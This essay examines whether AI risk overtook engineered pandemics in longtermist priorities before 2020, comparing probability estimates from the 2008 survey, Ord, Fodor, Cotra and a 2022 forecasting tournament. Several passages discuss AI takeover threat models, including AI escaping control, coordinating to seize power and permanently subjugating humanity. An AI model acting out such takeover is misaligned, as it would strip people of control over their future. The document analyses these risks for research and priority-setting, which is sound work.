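# Did AI already outrank engineered pandemics in longtermist priorities before 2020?

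## The claim that AI overtook biosecurity and how to test it

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists pay special attention to events that could cut that future short, and they have devoted much of their effort to two of these, a catastrophe from advanced AI and an engineered pandemic. According to a common account, engineered pandemics were the leading concern, or at least an equal one, until about 2020, when AI overtook them. This sounds plausible because ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and AI has filled the news ever since. Whether it is true depends on how longtermists ranked the two risks before 2020.

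Most of the people concerned belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres divide the study of existential risk into three waves. Transhumanist and techno-utopian ideas shaped the first, and the second grew out of longtermism and effective altruism. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Benjamin Todd recalls learning the argument for longtermism from researchers at Oxford before the philosopher William MacAskill helped to coin the term. An early ranking can therefore rest on longtermist reasoning without using the word.

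An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) uses a similar definition from the philosopher Toby Ord: "a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large worldwide harm, which may fall short of extinction. Todd illustrates the difference with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of people before civilisation recovers and one that kills everybody. Someone who counts only people alive today would judge the second war about 1% worse, but a longtermist would judge it far worse because it also prevents all later generations from existing.

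That distinction can change the order of the two causes. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but the survivors would probably rebuild. So pandemics may rank higher among global catastrophic risks than among existential ones, without anyone having changed their mind. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the case for preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters does not depend on longtermism, and they base their own case on standard cost-benefit analysis. A government that spends more on pandemics than on AI has therefore not necessarily made any longtermist judgement.

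"AI risk" here means the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI, mainly from systems that escape human control. An engineered pandemic is an outbreak of a pathogen that people have deliberately modified or made. Biosecurity is work to prevent or withstand biological catastrophes, whether natural, accidental or deliberate, so it covers much more than engineered pandemics.

Two organisations matter most to the history. Open Philanthropy, which began within the charity evaluator GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving, was the largest longtermist funder of the period. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation founded by Todd and MacAskill, publishes a ranking of world problems.

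### Who makes the claim

People more often assume that AI overtook biosecurity than argue for it. In *AIxBio looks pretty bad and it would be great to see more*, Tyler John suspects that too many people working on global catastrophic risks "have moved into working on AI alignment and reliability issues" and that too few work on biology. (Alignment means trying to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.) John blames incentives: AI is the new frontier of technology, experience with it helps a career, and the work carries more status. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes former effective altruists who now identify solely as people working on AI safety. According to the essay, making human-level AI go well is "functionally all that matters" for the most prominent groups and individuals.

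Neither John nor the essay quite claims that AI overtook biosecurity. John complains about the balance of workers, not about which risk is greater, and people could have left biosecurity for AI even if AI was already ahead. The essay raises the concern that AI is crowding out the whole habit of comparing causes. Both describe movement towards AI, but movement alone doesn't show how the two causes ranked at the start.

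Other accounts put the change earlier or imply that there was none. Todd says that 80,000 Hours first wrote about catastrophic pandemics in 2014, then asked whether there might be even bigger existential risks, and in 2016 concluded that AI was the most likely source of the next great transformation. If that sequence reflects a ranking, AI moved ahead four years earlier than in the usual account. It may not reflect one, though, since Todd also says that the organisation had been tracking AI long before 2016. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* also dates the organisation's warnings about AI to 2016 and denies that they are a reaction to ChatGPT. An adviser has an interest in having been early, so what 80,000 Hours published at the time is better evidence than its later recollections.

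Evidence from outside 80,000 Hours supports the same conclusion. Claire Zabel (2017), then at Open Philanthropy, told an audience of effective altruists that they had known about biosecurity for a while but had not studied it as deeply as AI, farm animal welfare or global poverty. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that many longtermists regard AI as the leading source of existential risk this century, citing one work from 2008 and one from 2020. This evidence is limited, because people may not study causes in order of priority, and two citations can't show how widely a view was held. Still, it counts against the usual account, which requires biosecurity to have ranked ahead of AI at the end of 2019.

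### Four meanings of "outranks"

"AI outranks biosecurity" can mean at least four things:

- A catastrophe from AI is more probable than one from an engineered pandemic.
- The next dollar or worker does more good in AI than in biosecurity.
- Funders and employers have actually committed more money and staff to AI.
- More people name AI as their top cause.

In a short post in *Ajeya's Quick takes*, Ajeya Cotra (2025) distinguishes how likely a risk is from how much another worker would help. Cotra puts existential risk from AI at roughly 20–30% and from biology at roughly 1–3%, and calls AI "a lot more important overall". But Cotra also advises many generalists, people good at operations, research or getting things done, to leave AI for biosecurity. Cotra argues that biosecurity is more neglected and offers plenty of straightforward work, such as detecting pathogens and stockpiling protective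 equipment.

Cotra's ranges show how demanding this advice is. If the two catastrophes are equally bad, the value of one more worker can be measured as the probability of the catastrophe times the fraction of that probability the worker removes. At the midpoints of the ranges, 25% for AI and 2% for biosecurity, the AI risk is 12.5 times as large. A worker then does more good in biosecurity only if the fraction of risk they would remove there is more than 12.5 times the fraction they would remove in AI. At the extremes of the ranges, this multiple runs from about 7 to 30.

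That can happen. Longtermists commonly compare problems by scale (how large a problem is), neglectedness (how little is spent on it) and solvability (how much extra effort would achieve). Suppose each doubling of the workforce removes the same fraction of the risk in AI as in biosecurity. If one field is a tenth the size of the other, an extra worker there removes about ten times as large a fraction of its risk. Neglectedness alone therefore gives a factor of about 10, and the smaller field could reach 12.5 if its problems are also easier to solve.

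Cotra is tentative about this, says that biology is not her field, and defers partly to a colleague on the size of the risk. Eli Lifland, posting as elifland, replied that percentages of existential risk leave out the value of shaping how well things go if AI does not end in disaster. Cotra accepted this as a reason for some people to stay in AI, but thought that most generalists in AI work on takeover and misuse, and that the comparison with biology is fair for that work.

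*Longtermists should work on AI* gives the opposite career advice. Its author is more than 75% confident that longtermists should strongly consider working on AI or on things that influence its development, and says this depends mainly on how severe biological risk is. But Cotra recommends biosecurity despite giving a low figure for biological risk. People can therefore agree that AI is the larger risk and still disagree about which field the next worker should join.

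Funding can rank causes differently from other measures, or in the same order for different reasons. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports that 86% of one year's grant money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a funder of work on existential risk, went to AI and 7% to biosecurity. This ratio of about 12 to 1 does not show that the fund considers AI 12 times as important, because grant totals also depend on who applies, what the work costs and how much other funders already cover. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, says that AI safety gets the most emphasis in the movement, but that global health and development has received much more money than AI for many years.

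Counting how many people rank a cause first is also a flawed measure, because it ignores lower rankings. In *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*, a write-up of a regular survey of effective altruists, half of the respondents rated biosecurity a near-top priority or higher, but far fewer chose it as their top priority than chose AI or global poverty. Climate change had a low average rating, but a surprisingly large group put it first. Many people rank biosecurity second or third, so it looks weak in any count of first choices.

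One person can hold several of these rankings at once. Someone with Cotra's numbers would name AI as the top cause in a survey but tell a mechanical engineer to go into biosecurity. If that person ran a foundation, most of its money might still go to AI because more AI groups had applied. A quotation from such a person could support either side of the argument about whether AI overtook biosecurity.

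### Reversal, widening gap and late crossing

Testing the claim means following one measure at a time from before 2020 to after it. In a reversal, the higher-ranked cause changes over that period. In a widening gap, the same cause stays ahead and its lead grows. In a late crossing, biosecurity led at some earlier date, but AI had passed it by the end of 2019. Open Philanthropy is the obvious place to look for a late crossing, since biosecurity ranked first in its early comparison of global catastrophic risks.

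The usual account, that AI overtook biosecurity after 2020, requires biosecurity to have ranked higher at the end of 2019. One sound measurement from 2018 or 2019 with AI ahead is enough to refute it on that measure, unless biosecurity regained the lead before 2020. Measurements from 2023 onwards with AI far ahead can't support it, because AI would also be far ahead if it had already led before 2020 and its lead had grown.

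Even a widening gap needs care, because a lead can grow as a difference while it shrinks as a ratio. Here is an invented case, in which a funder gives these shares of its budget to the two causes:

| | Before 2020 | After 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 20% | 40% |
| Biosecurity | 10% | 25% |
| Difference | 10 points | 15 points |
| Ratio | 2 | 1.6 |

AI leads biosecurity throughout, so the ranking doesn't reverse. AI's share of the money rises from 20% to 40%, while biosecurity's rises from 10% to 25%. AI's lead therefore grows from 10 percentage points to 15, but the ratio of its share to biosecurity's falls from 2 to 1.6. Biosecurity's part of the two causes' combined funding rises from a third to 38%.

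Both descriptions are correct. The difference shows how much more of the whole budget AI takes, while the ratio shows how the funder weighs one cause against the other. For probabilities, the ratio is usually more useful because it sets the threshold in arguments like Cotra's. A claim that "the gap widened" is ambiguous unless it specifies which measure it means.

### What the labels cover

All of these tests depend on "AI" and "biosecurity" meaning the same thing in both years, and often they do not. Todd argues for working on biological risk by first noting that major pandemics arise every few decades, and only then turns to engineered ones. Coefficient Giving's fund is called "Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness", and according to Longterm Wiki, a site that summarises documents on long-term risks, it also supports work on biological risks that AI amplifies. Spending under such a heading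 is an upper limit on what longtermists spend against engineered pandemics, and the actual amount may be well below it.

"AI risk" is also a broad category. 80,000 Hours includes in it the danger that malicious people use AI to design new bioweapons, though an AI-designed pathogen fits just as naturally under biology. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* also includes the use of AI by dictators and others to concentrate power among the AI risks at the top of 80,000 Hours' ranking. When Lifland asked Cotra how cases involving both AI and pathogens were counted, Cotra guessed that the 1–3% for biology included people who use AI to make pathogens, but not a misaligned AI that uses a bioweapon to seize power. Defences against pandemics would also help against that AI, so Cotra conceded that the comparison somewhat favours AI.

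The categories also change over time. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* reports an impression that longtermists have shifted over the last few years from events that would kill everyone towards situations such as extreme power concentration. If "AI" now includes concerns that nobody classed as AI in 2015, its lead can grow because the category is broader. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* counted only organisations' last two years of work, because many earlier grantees had pivoted to AI, and expects corrections to move each slice by no more than a few percent. That would hardly affect AI's 86%, but moving biosecurity's 7% by three points either way would change the ratio from 12 to 1 to about 9 to 1 or 22 to 1, with AI still ahead.

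These distortions bias comparisons in different directions, so some comparisons are better evidence than others. If a source counts only loss of control as AI risk, counts every kind of pandemic as biological risk, and still ranks AI higher, AI's lead over engineered pandemics alone must be larger. Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020), one in ten for unaligned AI and one in thirty for engineered pandemics over the coming century, cover nearly comparable categories. If a source also counts bioweapons and dictators under "AI", a higher ranking for AI is much weaker evidence that it outranked engineered pandemics.

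## Probability estimates for AI and engineered pandemics

The first of the four meanings of "outranks", which risk is more probable, is the simplest to follow over time because a few people have estimated both risks on the same occasion. These paired estimates are far more useful than single figures. People who estimate existential risk disagree so widely about its level that comparing one person's figure for AI with another's for pandemics mostly shows which person is more pessimistic.

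### The 2008 survey

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed, held a conference on global catastrophic risks. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a notice of the event, it brought together experts on different risks and scholars from many disciplines, and the topics included nuclear terrorism, asteroids, pandemics and nanotechnology. Participants also filled in an informal survey, giving their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, published the medians:

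| Median estimate, before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |

Engineered pandemics are estimated to be three times as likely as AI to kill at least a million people, and twice as likely to kill at least a billion. For human extinction, the estimate is higher for AI, at 5% compared with 2% for engineered pandemics.

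The order reverses because the AI estimates hardly fall as the severity increases. The median estimates for AI killing a billion people and for AI causing extinction are the same, so respondents may have expected an AI that killed a billion people to go on to kill everyone. For pandemics, the extinction estimate is only a fifth of the estimate for a billion deaths. This interpretation is rough because medians for separate questions need not come from the same respondent. Whether AI outranked biology in 2008 therefore depended on the severity of the catastrophe, and longtermists care most about extinction.

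AI tied for first in that column with weapons based on molecular nanotechnology, the building of things atom by atom. Both had a median of 5%, and war of all kinds had 4%. The respondents placed AI ahead of engineered pandemics but did not single it out as the greatest danger of the century.

Sandberg and Bostrom tell readers to take the results with a grain of salt. They do not give the number of respondents, and they left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. If a third of the participants skipped the AI question because they thought the chance was nil, counting them as zeros would lower the median to what is now the 25th percentile of the answers, and AI's lead over pandemics as an extinction risk might disappear. The AI question also covered all deaths caused by AI, while the pandemic question covered only the single biggest outbreak. This difference lowers the pandemic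 estimates relative to AI's at the smaller death tolls, where pandemics led anyway, but matters little for extinction.

The respondents also advised policymakers, and someone who read only that advice might have guessed that biology came first. They showed much interest in defences against the misuse of biotechnology, and some discussed a global body to govern it. On AI and other emerging technologies, they were split between refusing to fund the work and running crash programmes to get it into the right hands.

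### Estimates from 2009 to 2019

Aird (2020), who worked with the research group Convergence Analysis, collected published estimates of existential risk in a public database and last updated it in May 2020. Only two of its pre-2020 sources give figures for both AI and engineered biology: the 2008 survey and *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, a report by Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) for the Global Challenges Foundation.

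Pamlin and Armstrong estimated the chance of an "infinite impact", meaning that civilisation collapses and never recovers or that all human life ends. Aird's entries list their estimates as 0–10% for AI over the next 100 years and 0.0001% for synthetic biology, the design and construction of new organisms. At 5%, the middle of its range, AI would be 50,000 times as likely as synthetic biology to have an infinite impact.

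That ratio is unreliable. Aird took the figures second-hand from an appendix by Beard and colleagues, and the number for synthetic biology is identical to the one for ordinary pandemics, which looks odd. If the true synthetic biology figure were a hundred times larger, AI at 5% would still lead by 500 to one. The bigger problem is that AI's range starts at zero, so it does not strictly put AI ahead of anything. Pamlin and Armstrong call their numbers placeholders, to be refined later by better methods. In a 2014 interview that Aird lists, Armstrong put the chance that humanity would not survive AI at between a third and a half, and remarked that the number "fluctuates a lot".

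Other researchers estimated one risk at a time. In a 2017 survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that machines with human-level abilities would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as extinction. In the same year, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie put the risk of an existential catastrophe from biological warfare or terrorism at 0.00019% a year, or about 0.02% over a century. Their estimates of the risk of such a catastrophe from a global pandemic ranged up to 0.008% a year, or 0.8% over a century, though Aird could not tell whether this included accidents with engineered pathogens.

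In these figures, the estimate for AI is at least six times the one for engineered pandemics, but the machine-learning researchers were given no time limit and answered a different question from Millett and Snyder-Beattie. Such comparisons can easily mislead. The database's entries for AI include 0.05% and 50%, and comparing the lower one with Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics would make the pandemic risk look more than 60 times as high as the AI risk.

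### Ord's one in ten and one in thirty

The best-known estimates are Ord's in *The Precipice*, which put the risk from unaligned AI at 1 in 10, three times the 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. He rates the other named risks far lower, with nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each and natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000. He puts the total risk at about 1 in 6, so AI makes up about 60% of it and engineered pandemics 20%.

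The book's figures predate the COVID-19 pandemic, although it reached shops in March 2020, just as the virus hit Britain and the United States in full force. In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), a talk to effective altruists, Ord recalls that the text was already locked when the outbreak began in late 2019. Ord's ranking therefore belongs to the period before 2020, a period in which the usual account puts biosecurity ahead. It is one person's ranking, but Ord was influential. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Ord for the 80,000 Hours podcast, credits Ord with recruiting MacAskill and, together with MacAskill, starting both effective altruism and longtermism.

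Ord explained the numbers in that interview, which Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) published as *#72* in the week of the book's release. The figure for AI is a product of two others. Ord sees about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if they do, a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future:

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

In a passage that Aird quotes, Ord says that the 50% agrees with surveys of AI experts and of the public. The 20% chance of failure has weaker support, mainly that the people trying to align AI find the problem extremely difficult. The ranking also depends on this figure. If Ord had kept the 50% but put the chance of failure at 7%, his estimates for AI and engineered pandemics would have been about equal.

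For pandemics, Ord starts from natural risks in the interview rather than multiplying probabilities in this way. Humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries, which would be very unlikely if nature posed a risk of even 1% per century, and Ord puts the risk from natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000. He puts the risk from engineered pandemics more than 300 times higher because someone might be trying to kill as many people as possible. He thinks little of this risk comes from research that makes existing diseases more dangerous, and more comes from biological warfare and from cults that want everyone dead. The size of the increase is Ord's judgement, and he gives no intermediate steps that a doubtful listener could dispute.

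Both figures already account for the efforts Ord expects people to make. If the world mostly kept ignoring these dangers, his total would be about 1 in 3 instead of 1 in 6. He expects near misses to alarm people about both AI and engineered pathogens, but does not say how much the response would reduce each risk. The three-to-one ratio compares the risks that remain after that response, and the ranking could be different without it.

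Ord's estimates also need to be compared with care to those from 2008, when survey respondents estimated the risk of extinction. Ord counts any permanent loss of humanity's potential, and dates the catastrophe to when that loss becomes unavoidable. An AI that took power but kept people alive would therefore count under his definition but not as extinction. So would a pandemic from which civilisation never recovered, but the wider definition may well add more to the estimate for AI.

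### How firm the ranking is

Ord warns that the estimates show only the right order of magnitude and that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". AI's lead over engineered pandemics is also a factor of 3. With that margin, the range is about 3% to 30% for AI and about 1% to 10% for engineered pandemics. At the extremes of these ranges, pandemics would lead by three to one or AI would lead by 27 to one.

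In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Aird wonders whether even this margin is too narrow, since uncertainty about orders of magnitude may remain after a decade of research. The early sources are also not independent. The Future of Humanity Institute hosted the 2008 conference and employed Armstrong and Ord, and Pamlin and Armstrong list Ord and Sandberg among those who helped with their report. Aird warns that many estimators had probably seen each other's numbers.

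These limitations are a serious problem for anyone who wants to know how dangerous AI is, but they matter much less in a history of priorities, where the question is which risk these people believed to be larger. In 2019 Ord believed that AI was the larger risk and gave a numerical estimate to that effect.

A harder difficulty is what the 1 in 10 refers to. Aird could not find an exact definition of "unaligned AI" in the book and lists five things that it might cover:

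- AI systems that do not even try to do what their operators want
- systems that try, but make catastrophic mistakes
- systems that faithfully serve a malicious or power-hungry operator
- systems that follow the values people think they have instead of the ones they would hold on reflection
- systems that cause trouble as a by-product, for example by unsettling nuclear strategy

Ord's chapter concentrates on an AI that seizes control, but also mentions deliberate misuse and a gradual shift to a future that AI controls. So his 10% estimate might cover all of these risks, or only some of them, with the rest negligible, or it might leave out risks that he took seriously but did not estimate.

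If Ord's estimate left out some AI catastrophes that don't involve loss of control, AI in the broad sense led engineered pandemics by more than three to one. If it included them all, loss of control alone led by less. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most tasks) at about 12%. Half of this comes from loss of control, and the other half includes wars and engineered pandemics that AI makes worse. Halving Ord's figure in the same way gives 5% for loss of control, about 1.5 times the 3.3% for engineered pandemics. Some of the risk removed would then belong under biology as much as under AI, and adding 1.7 percentage points of it to the pandemic figure would close the gap.

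### Critics who lowered both numbers

James Fodor, whose response to the book Aird also entered in the database, thought both of Ord's figures far too high. Fodor split each catastrophe into stages, guessed the chance of each stage given the ones before it, and multiplied. For an engineered pandemic that kills everyone there were five:

1. A pathogen capable of it can exist at all: 1%.
2. It becomes technically feasible within a century: 10%.
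3. Someone makes and releases it: 20%.
4. Public health measures fail in every major country: 10%.
5. Tests, drugs and vaccines come too late: 10%.

The product is 0.0002%, or two in a million. For AI, Fodor kept Ord's 50% for the arrival of a sufficiently capable system and gave 10% to each of three further steps: the system gains the power to dominate humanity, it has a reason to do so, and it either kills everyone or keeps power permanently. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.05%.

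Fodor's AI figure is 200 times lower than Ord's, and his pandemic figure is more than 10,000 times lower. Fodor, the sceptic, therefore puts AI further ahead of pandemics than Ord does, at 250 to one. That ratio is partly an artefact, because the pandemic estimate covers only extinction while the AI estimate also covers permanent subjugation, and because the pandemic estimate multiplies a longer chain of small fractions. But the ranking holds even if the probability of the first pandemic stage is raised from 1% to 50%, which brings the pandemic estimate to 0.01% and leaves AI ahead by five to one.

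Fodor asked readers not to take the numbers very seriously, and the replies disputed the inputs. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to treating power and motive as separate stages with a 10% probability each. Shah thought that if many AI systems wanted to take power, they could very probably coordinate to do it, and so gave the two stages together about 10%. Shah also thought an AI that had subjugated humanity was very unlikely to relent later. With an 80% chance that such AI arrives, the total probability was about 8%, close to Ord's figure.

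Will Bradshaw disputed the idea that hardly anyone would want such a biological weapon. The Soviet Union spent heavily on pathogens meant to spread widely and kill civilians, whether or not that made strategic sense. Bradshaw also pointed out that a pathogen can be physically possible even if evolution has never produced it. Each of these points would raise Fodor's pandemic figure, but it would have to rise 250-fold to equal the AI figure, assuming the latter stayed the same.

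*Exaggerating the risks*, a series of posts critical of effective altruists' estimates, argues that Ord gives too little support for his 1 in 30 estimate for engineered pandemics. It also argues that Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates, many of them orders of magnitude lower, have little credible support. Anyone persuaded by this should lower their estimate for engineered pandemics, which widens AI's lead unless their AI estimate falls too. A critic defending the usual account would have to argue that longtermists before 2020 gave AI too high a probability and knew it, which neither Fodor nor the series does.

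### The 2022 tournament

Until 2022 the evidence consisted of an informal poll and the judgements of a few individuals. From June to October of that year, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests). Participants made forecasts alone and then in teams, and tried to persuade one another. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000.

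| Median forecast, by 2100 | AI | Engineered pathogens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, experts | 3% | 1% | 3 |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.01% | 38 |
| Catastrophe, experts | 12% | 3% | 4 |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.8% | 2.7 |

Both groups put AI first on both measures. The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out, so the excitement about chatbots that followed cannot explain the result.

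The experts' ratio for extinction matches Ord's, but it compares estimates from two different groups, 3% from specialists in AI and 1% from specialists in biological risk. People who choose a field because its risks frighten them will tend to give high estimates, and if this tendency is stronger among AI specialists, it inflates the ratio. The superforecasters' ratio doesn't have this problem, because the same people judged both risks. It is as high as 38 to one because they thought extinction by pathogen almost impossible. Their two estimates differ by less than 0.4 percentage points, compared with two points for the experts.

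The superforecasters' ranking is poor evidence of what longtermists prioritised, because superforecasters as a group are not longtermists. But it does show that someone can consider extinction from either cause very unlikely and still put AI first, as Fodor did.

### Estimates since the tournament

In February 2024, Ord gave a talk on what had changed since the book. COVID-19 and the arrival of ChatGPT were the two events most likely to have changed the ranking, but Ord declined to give new estimates. The old ones were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and Ord said none had "moved that far". Ord thought that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, while the news on pandemics and AI was mixed, with no clear direction.

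On pandemics, Ord was dismayed by how the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had performed. Spending on defence against future outbreaks was disappointing, and risky research on pathogens continued much as before. Language models might also help more people to make biological weapons. But several vaccines had arrived within a year, when the previous record was ten years. Ord was also hopeful about cleaner indoor air and genetic sequencing that can detect unknown pathogens.

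On AI, the race between large technology companies was bad news and the new interest of governments was good. The move from game-playing agents to language models had both good and bad effects. Language models had absorbed a vast amount of human writing about right and wrong and were not agents by nature, but Ord expected people to build agents out of them.

After the worst pandemic in a century and the launch of ChatGPT, Ord's ratio of AI risk to engineered pandemic risk was still roughly three to one. Ord is the only person covered here who gave figures for both risks before 2020 and revisited them afterwards, so his estimates are the best test of whether anyone's ranking changed. They do not show that other people's rankings stayed the same, and the talk came before most of the recent progress in AI.

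Cotra's figures from 2025, 20–30% for AI and 1–3% for biology, point to a wider gap. Here is how they compare with the earlier pairs, leaving out Pamlin and Armstrong, whose range for AI includes zero, and Fodor, who was answering Ord:

| Estimate | Formed | AI to biology | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom's survey | 2008 | 2.5 to 1 | 3 |
| Ord | 2019 | 3 to 1 | 6.7 |
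| Tournament experts | 2022 | 3 to 1 | 2 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | 38 to 1 | 0.4 |
| Ord, revisited | 2024 | about 3 to 1 | about 7 |
| Cotra | 2025 | 7 to 1 up to 30 to 1 | 17 to 29 |

AI leads in every row, so for extinction and existential catastrophe the order did not change after 2020. Whether the ratio grew is much less clear. It at least doubles between Ord's estimates in the second row and Cotra's in the last, but these are the views of two people, and Cotra might have given the same answer in 2019. Cotra's figure is higher than Ord's for AI and lower than his 3.3% for biology, and both differences widen the ratio. The group ratios are similar, at 2.5 to one for the 2008 respondents and 3 to one for the 2022 experts, though the participants and questions differed.

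The order changed on one measure, the probability of killing roughly a billion people. In 2008 the median respondent thought an engineered pandemic was twice as likely as AI to kill a billion people. In 2022 the experts thought AI was four times as likely as an engineered pandemic to kill a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, and the superforecasters thought it was nearly three times as likely. The respondents were different and the questions differed a little, but the change is large. No pair of estimates from the years between covers deaths short of extinction, so the order could have changed before or after 2020. Someone who remembers engineered pandemics as the more likely source of a disaster on that scale may be remembering correctly, at least as far back as 2008.

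## Why many longtermists put AI first, and who put biological risk first

Someone can think a disastrous engineered pandemic is more likely than an AI disaster and still put AI first. Sam Altman took this view in a 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, some months before he co-founded OpenAI. He called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought an engineered virus was "more certain to happen" but unlikely to kill everyone, whereas AI could.

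Longtermists had been comparing the two risks by severity for more than a decade. Their case for putting AI first has four premises:

- Extinction, or a collapse with no recovery, matters far more than any disaster that humanity survives.
- Most pandemics, even engineered ones, would leave survivors.
- An AI that escaped human control could stop survivors from recovering.
- AI affects how good the future is, as well as whether there is one.

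### How much worse extinction is

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) counted smallpox, the Black Death and both world wars among the disasters humanity can endure. Bostrom wrote that for humanity as a whole they were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) assume that, without extinction, humanity would keep a population of 10 billion for 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* lasted. Extinction would then mean losing 1.6 × 10¹⁶ years of life. A pandemic that killed a billion people, each with 50 years left, would mean losing 5 × 10¹⁰. Extinction is 320,000 times as bad on these assumptions, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of it outweighs a billion certain deaths.

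A government that discounts future benefits would not accept that sum. Millett and Snyder-Beattie calculate that a discount rate of 1% to 5% a year cuts the value of preventing extinction by three to five orders of magnitude. They reply that most in-depth philosophical work on the question gives future people's lives the same inherent value as present ones.

A more awkward objection for longtermists is that a disaster can do permanent damage without killing everyone. The biological disasters that worried Open Philanthropy might kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, a larger share of humanity than either world war or the 1918 flu killed. In the 2017 talk *Biosecurity as an EA Cause Area*, Zabel said that deaths on that scale could threaten the long-term future.

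The 2008 survey's medians allow a rough test of this objection, if one treats them as a single person's views. For engineered pandemics, the 10% for a billion deaths and 2% for extinction leave 8% for disasters in between, while AI's 5% for both leaves nothing. If *x* is the chance that an in-between disaster ruins humanity's prospects for good, the two risks are equal when

2% + 8% × *x* = 5%

so *x* would have to be 37.5%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume only 10%, and that is for attacks that kill more than five billion people. At 10%, the pandemic total rises from 2% to 2.8% and AI still leads. The objection narrows the gap, but only someone very pessimistic about recovery could use it to reverse the order.

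A commenter on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, writing after 2020, raises the same worry about nuclear war, which could wreck international cooperation or liberal democracy without killing everyone. They still think concern for future generations favours work on AI and, to a lesser extent, biology.

### Whether anyone would survive a pandemic

Armstrong told The Next Web (2014) that AI was one of the few dangers that could end the species, and that with many others it was "surprisingly hard to get to an extinction risk". He said in Metro US's *Will the rise of artificial intelligence mean the end of civilization?* that a nuclear war or an epidemic could easily kill 95% of people, but that killing everyone would be harder. If 95% of seven billion people died, 350 million would remain.

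Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept much of this, even though they want more work on the risk of biological extinction. To cause human extinction, a disease would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance, and get past detection and treatment. They know of only one mammal species that disease has wiped out, a rat on Christmas Island.

They object that this reassurance is based on natural diseases, and somebody who designs a pathogen isn't bound by what evolution tends to produce. Disease has also come close to wiping out whole peoples. After contact with Europeans, the Massachusett lost 86% of their population and the Western Abenaki 98%. A few groups have wanted human extinction. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons for that purpose, though no such group has yet had the means.

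Even a 98% loss would leave 140 million of seven billion people alive, so the history is as much evidence for Armstrong's view as it is cause for alarm. But biologists could list what a pathogen would have to overcome because they had long studied epidemics, while nobody in 2014 could make a similar list for superhuman AI, which did not exist. Some of AI's apparent deadliness may have reflected how little anyone knew about what would stop it.

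### Whether anyone would recover from AI

Survivors of a pandemic can rebuild, but survivors of an AI takeover would still have to contend with the AI. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent system that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Living on a remote island would not protect anyone from that. An AI could also leave people alive but permanently powerless, which Bostrom counts as an existential disaster too.

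The astronomer Martin Rees, who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, doubted that machines would take over. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Martin Rees on the Prospects for Humanity* (2018), he argued that evolution favoured both aggression and intelligence in animals, whereas people design computers and need not make them aggressive. When the interviewer, Ariel Conn, asked about an extremely competent but badly designed AI, Rees gave examples such as unexplained credit decisions and driverless cars, which did not address her point. Bostrom's calculator isn't aggressive either, but it kills people because its goal leaves no room for them.

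The calculator example also has a gap. Bostrom assumes that the system's intellectual advantage gives it the power to carry out its plan, and a sceptic would deny that. The economist Robin Hanson made a related argument in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). He expected people to see concrete signs of trouble before it was too late, so he thought it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk. Bostrom had argued that societies learn to manage dangers by trial and error, and that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe afterwards. This counts against Hanson's view only if no smaller failures come first, and in 2019 neither side could show whether they would.

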